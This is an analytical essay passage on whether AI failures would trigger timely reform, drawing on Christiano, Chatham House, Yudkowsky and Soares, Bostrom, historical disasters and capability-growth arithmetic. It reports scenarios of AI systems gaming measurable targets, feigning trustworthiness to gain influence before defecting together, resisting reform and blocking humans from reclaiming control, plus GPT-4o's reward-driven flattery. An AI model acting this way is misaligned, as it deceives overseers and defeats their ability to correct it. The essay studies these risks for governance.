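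In his story, companies come to earn profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and discouraging people from complaining. Investors believe their money is doing good because their advisers are skilled at convincing them that it is.

Christiano thinks iterative correction would work at first, with people noticing each problem, improving the measure and banning the worst abuses. But the economy eventually becomes too complicated for people to follow, so they hand the job of fixing the measures to AI systems as well, and those systems also learn by trial and error to satisfy something easy to measure. In the end, large attempts at reform meet resistance from millions of systems pursuing the old goals.

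Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would feel uneasy and some would demand change, but people really would be getting richer for a time, and informed opinion would be divided. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. The cycle of scandal and reform would not start because there would be no bankruptcy or crash to set it off.

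Crime figures show how an AI failure might stay hidden, and how people might catch it. Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, or 6,000. The city then adopts an automated system to reduce reported crime, and the system makes reporting more tedious. Burglaries rise to 11,000, but victims report only 40%, or 4,400. The official figure has fallen by 27% while burglary has risen by 10%. Governments already know about this weakness. The United States and Britain both run large surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered, including unreported ones, and a police system can't easily change those answers.

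Christiano's pessimism therefore depends on the independent measures failing too. That could happen if the people running the survey relied on AI systems that had learned to produce reassuring results. It could also happen for more ordinary reasons, as when Gujarat's pollution regulator left out the re-checks that would have shown whether its auditors were honest.

The essay offers no data, and one admiring reader conceded that it was light on concrete details. It is also hard to test, because a society where correction was quietly failing would look much like one where it was working. The most useful evidence would come from comparing the measures that AI systems optimize with other measures of the same thing that they don't optimize. If the two keep moving together, Christiano's first story is probably not happening yet.

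Christiano's second story ends suddenly. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. If people then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy, this would reward the appearance of trustworthiness. The systems could keep behaving well until a war or a large cyberattack, when many of them might stop cooperating at once. Christiano thinks it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but says he doesn't know how often.

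He also sees a drawback in fixing small failures early. Governments may not respond until they get a clear warning, and early fixes may prevent the medium-sized failures that would provide one. This is a good reason for companies to publish the small failures they fix, much as pilots report near misses to NASA, but it doesn't justify leaving faults in place to frighten the public.

### Whether a disaster would bring reform

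In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible in normal times, because the United States and China both want to lead, smaller countries fear losing access to the technology, and companies know far more than their regulators. They expect a crisis to make such rules possible by forcing quick decisions that any one party would find harder to block.

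Wilkinson and colleagues claim only that crises often produce rules of some kind, not that the rules would be good. They think the outcome depends on how people describe the crisis, whether anyone has recognized authority to act, whether a legal route already exists, and whether the main parties' interests are close enough to sustain a reform. They therefore recommend that governments draft treaties in advance and give public AI safety institutes formal powers for emergencies.

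The paper's account of the deadlock, published in March 2026, is slightly out of date. In September the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel resembles the back-channels the paper recommends, but it does not set a binding limit on what either country builds.

Earlier international shocks show how much depended on what was already in place.

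| Shock | Circumstances | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | Very little radiation released, almost all the harm domestic | No treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A framework treaty already signed, substitutes for the harmful chemicals in development | Montreal Protocol within about two years |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Fallout across Europe, an established nuclear agency | Two treaties in five months |
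| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Same agency, a clear cause, most of the damage in Japan | A voluntary action plan |
| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 | An established health agency, but a disputed origin and rivalry between governments | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

One comparison of such cases concludes that quick treaties tend to need an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests and a ready remedy. Five cases can't prove that, but Chernobyl and Fukushima support the point about cross-border harm. The same agency had clear evidence of the cause both times, but only Chernobyl, which contaminated many countries, led to treaties.

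Even Chernobyl is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the 1986 treaties dealt with responding to accidents. They oblige countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others and set up a system for helping one another afterwards. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

AI does badly on most of the five conditions. No international body has both the technical knowledge and the standing that the nuclear agency had in 1986. People could often dispute the cause of a failure, blaming the model, the company that used it or whoever gave it instructions. The Hugging Face attack had a known culprit within a week, but it did too little damage to frighten governments into a treaty.

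The public also has to understand what happened. One American campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. The campaigner argues that an event works as a warning only if people already believe that this kind of event would show AI to be dangerous, can recognize it quickly and know what to demand.

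Investigators would probably link thousands of deaths involving similar equipment faster than they do in this story. But understanding the cause is not enough. The FAA knew within weeks of the first 737 MAX crash that MCAS was involved, and it let the aircraft keep flying.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to stop it. Any disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and companies could draw the wrong lesson from it. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might ask for freedom to build better AI defences faster.

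Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a disaster that did not lead to adequate reform. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but such research was continuing largely unrestricted when they wrote in August 2025. They contrast this with the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. They suggest that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if enough people in government had prepared for it.

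They also doubt that AI companies could learn much from a disaster. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers identified a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and saw that the cabin's pure oxygen had made the fire worse. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft. If Anyone Builds It contrasts them with AI developers, who retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what inside the model produced it.

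That fairly describes what developers know about the inside of their models, but they can often find causes in the training. OpenAI connected GPT-4o's flattery to a reward signal, and part of the Hugging Face agents' behaviour to a particular training run. A company can learn from these diagnoses what to change, but not whether the tendency has gone, which is the weakness Yudkowsky and Soares are pointing to.

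In 2026, pessimists went through the most likely warning shots and found a reason to doubt that each would serve as a warning. Investigators might never trace a pandemic to AI, and people would want AI's help in fighting it. A spectacular military use of AI would make other armies want it too. Cyberattacks on power or water supplies might increase so gradually that people got used to them.

Others replied that no disaster is needed, because AI could kill politicians along with everyone else, and politicians who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. Their example is the atomic bomb, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. But this example shows that fear can also speed up a race. Those governments first tried to build the bomb, and the main treaty against its spread came in 1968. The United States similarly responded to the Soviet Union's launch of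 Sputnik in 1957 by spending more on science and missiles.

The AI laws that Illinois and New York passed before the Hugging Face attack are better evidence that governments can act without a disaster, though the laws are still untested.

The two camps disagree about how likely a useful warning is, but Chatham House, the campaigner, and Yudkowsky and Soares all want people to prepare before one comes. The history of the Dodd-Frank Act and the GDPR supports preparing early.

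### Trial and error when a failure could be final

A failure can serve as a warning only if people survive it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it would either destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could achieve.

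Bostrom points out that people learned to deal with epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters by trial and error, which was possible because these happened many times and humanity survived each one. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster afterwards, so he concludes that people must foresee such disasters and prevent them. One possible cause he lists is a superintelligence with badly chosen goals.

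This follows almost from the definition, and few defenders of iterative correction would dispute it. They can answer that people will learn from earlier, smaller failures how to avoid the final one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that developers must make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend on the first critical try, but rejects his further claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Similarly, a student pilot has to land safely on her first solo flight, but by then she has usually made plenty of bad landings with an instructor beside her.

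How much people can learn from earlier AI failures depends partly on how smoothly AI improves. Christiano expects each advance to add a little capability and come into wide use before the next one builds on it, according to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, whose writer mostly disagrees with him. If so, models slightly weaker than a dangerous one will already have misbehaved where people could see them. If capability jumps instead, the most recent failures will have come from systems unlike the dangerous one.

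Suppose that each serious AI failure has a 5% chance of being unrecoverable. If people never learn from these failures, the chance of at least one unrecoverable failure in a series of 20 is 64%. If instead every failure they survive leads to a reform that halves the danger from the next, that chance falls to about 10%. Roughly half of the remaining risk comes from the first failure, and learning from failures can't reduce that part.

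Bostrom and Christiano can therefore both be right, because trial and error could prevent most of the later disasters without preventing the first. The calculation is also optimistic, since few reforms halve a danger, and the danger from each failure would probably rise as AI systems became more capable and took on more important work. People also learn less from small failures if a fix merely hides them, as happened in some of the experiments on training away misbehaviour.

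### How much AI improves while a law is pending

Even a survivable failure that everyone understands gives little protection if the response comes too late. If AI capability doubles every d months and reform comes L months after the failure, capability will grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the rules change.

The nonprofit METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, estimated that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives roughly four months. The table applies both rates to three laws that Congress passed after a disaster.

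| Disaster and law | Lag in months | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's bankruptcy, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 | 4 times | 2 times |
| Bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, Dodd-Frank Act | 22 | 45 times | 9 times |
| First 737 MAX crash, 2020 aircraft certification act | 26 | 91 times | 13 times |

These lags are low estimates. Mortgage ratings had visibly failed more than a year before Lehman collapsed, and Dodd-Frank's lag is 36 months if counted from the mass downgrades of July 2007. Over that period, capability would have grown about 510-fold at the faster rate and 35-fold at the slower.

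Suppose a model that can do eight hours of skilled work causes a disaster, and Congress takes 26 months to respond. At the faster rate of progress, the models in use when the law passes could do tasks of about 730 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. At the slower rate, they could do tasks of about 105 hours, or nearly three weeks.

A model that can work 91 times as long is not 91 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on what people let it do and how closely they watch it. The trend in task length is uncertain too. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026.

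Some laws also stay useful longer than others as technology changes. A rule requiring two sensors instead of one addresses a single fault in a single design, but the duty Congress placed on Boeing to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA would still make sense if aircraft changed completely. Lawmakers who expect AI to change before they finish legislating can focus on what companies must disclose and who can order them to stop, rather than on the faults of today's models.

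By the same formula, if a much worse failure would require a model k times as capable as the one that gave the warning, people have d × log₂(k) months to respond. For k = 16, that is four doublings, or 16 months at the faster rate and 28 at the slower. A response as quick as the one to Enron would come in time at either rate, but one as slow as the response to the MAX crashes would come in time only at the slower rate, with two months to spare. Nobody knows the right value of k, and it would differ from one kind of failure to another.

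A regulator that already has the necessary power can act much faster than a legislature. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash. The White House accord gives no official that kind of power over an AI model.

Companies can move just as fast. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in less than a week, and at the faster rate capability grows by only about 4% in a week. But the version it restored was also sycophantic, and a little over three months passed before a less sycophantic model replaced it, enough time for capability to grow by about three quarters at the faster rate. Rolling back a model also works only while the company controls every copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using it.

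A system also gets harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined handing the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. Nobody else would be left to do the work, he said, and the AI systems would be able to stop anyone who tried to take it back. OpenAI met a very mild version of the problem in August 2025, when it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers because they missed it. A hospital or power company that had rebuilt its work around a model would have much better reasons to object to losing it.
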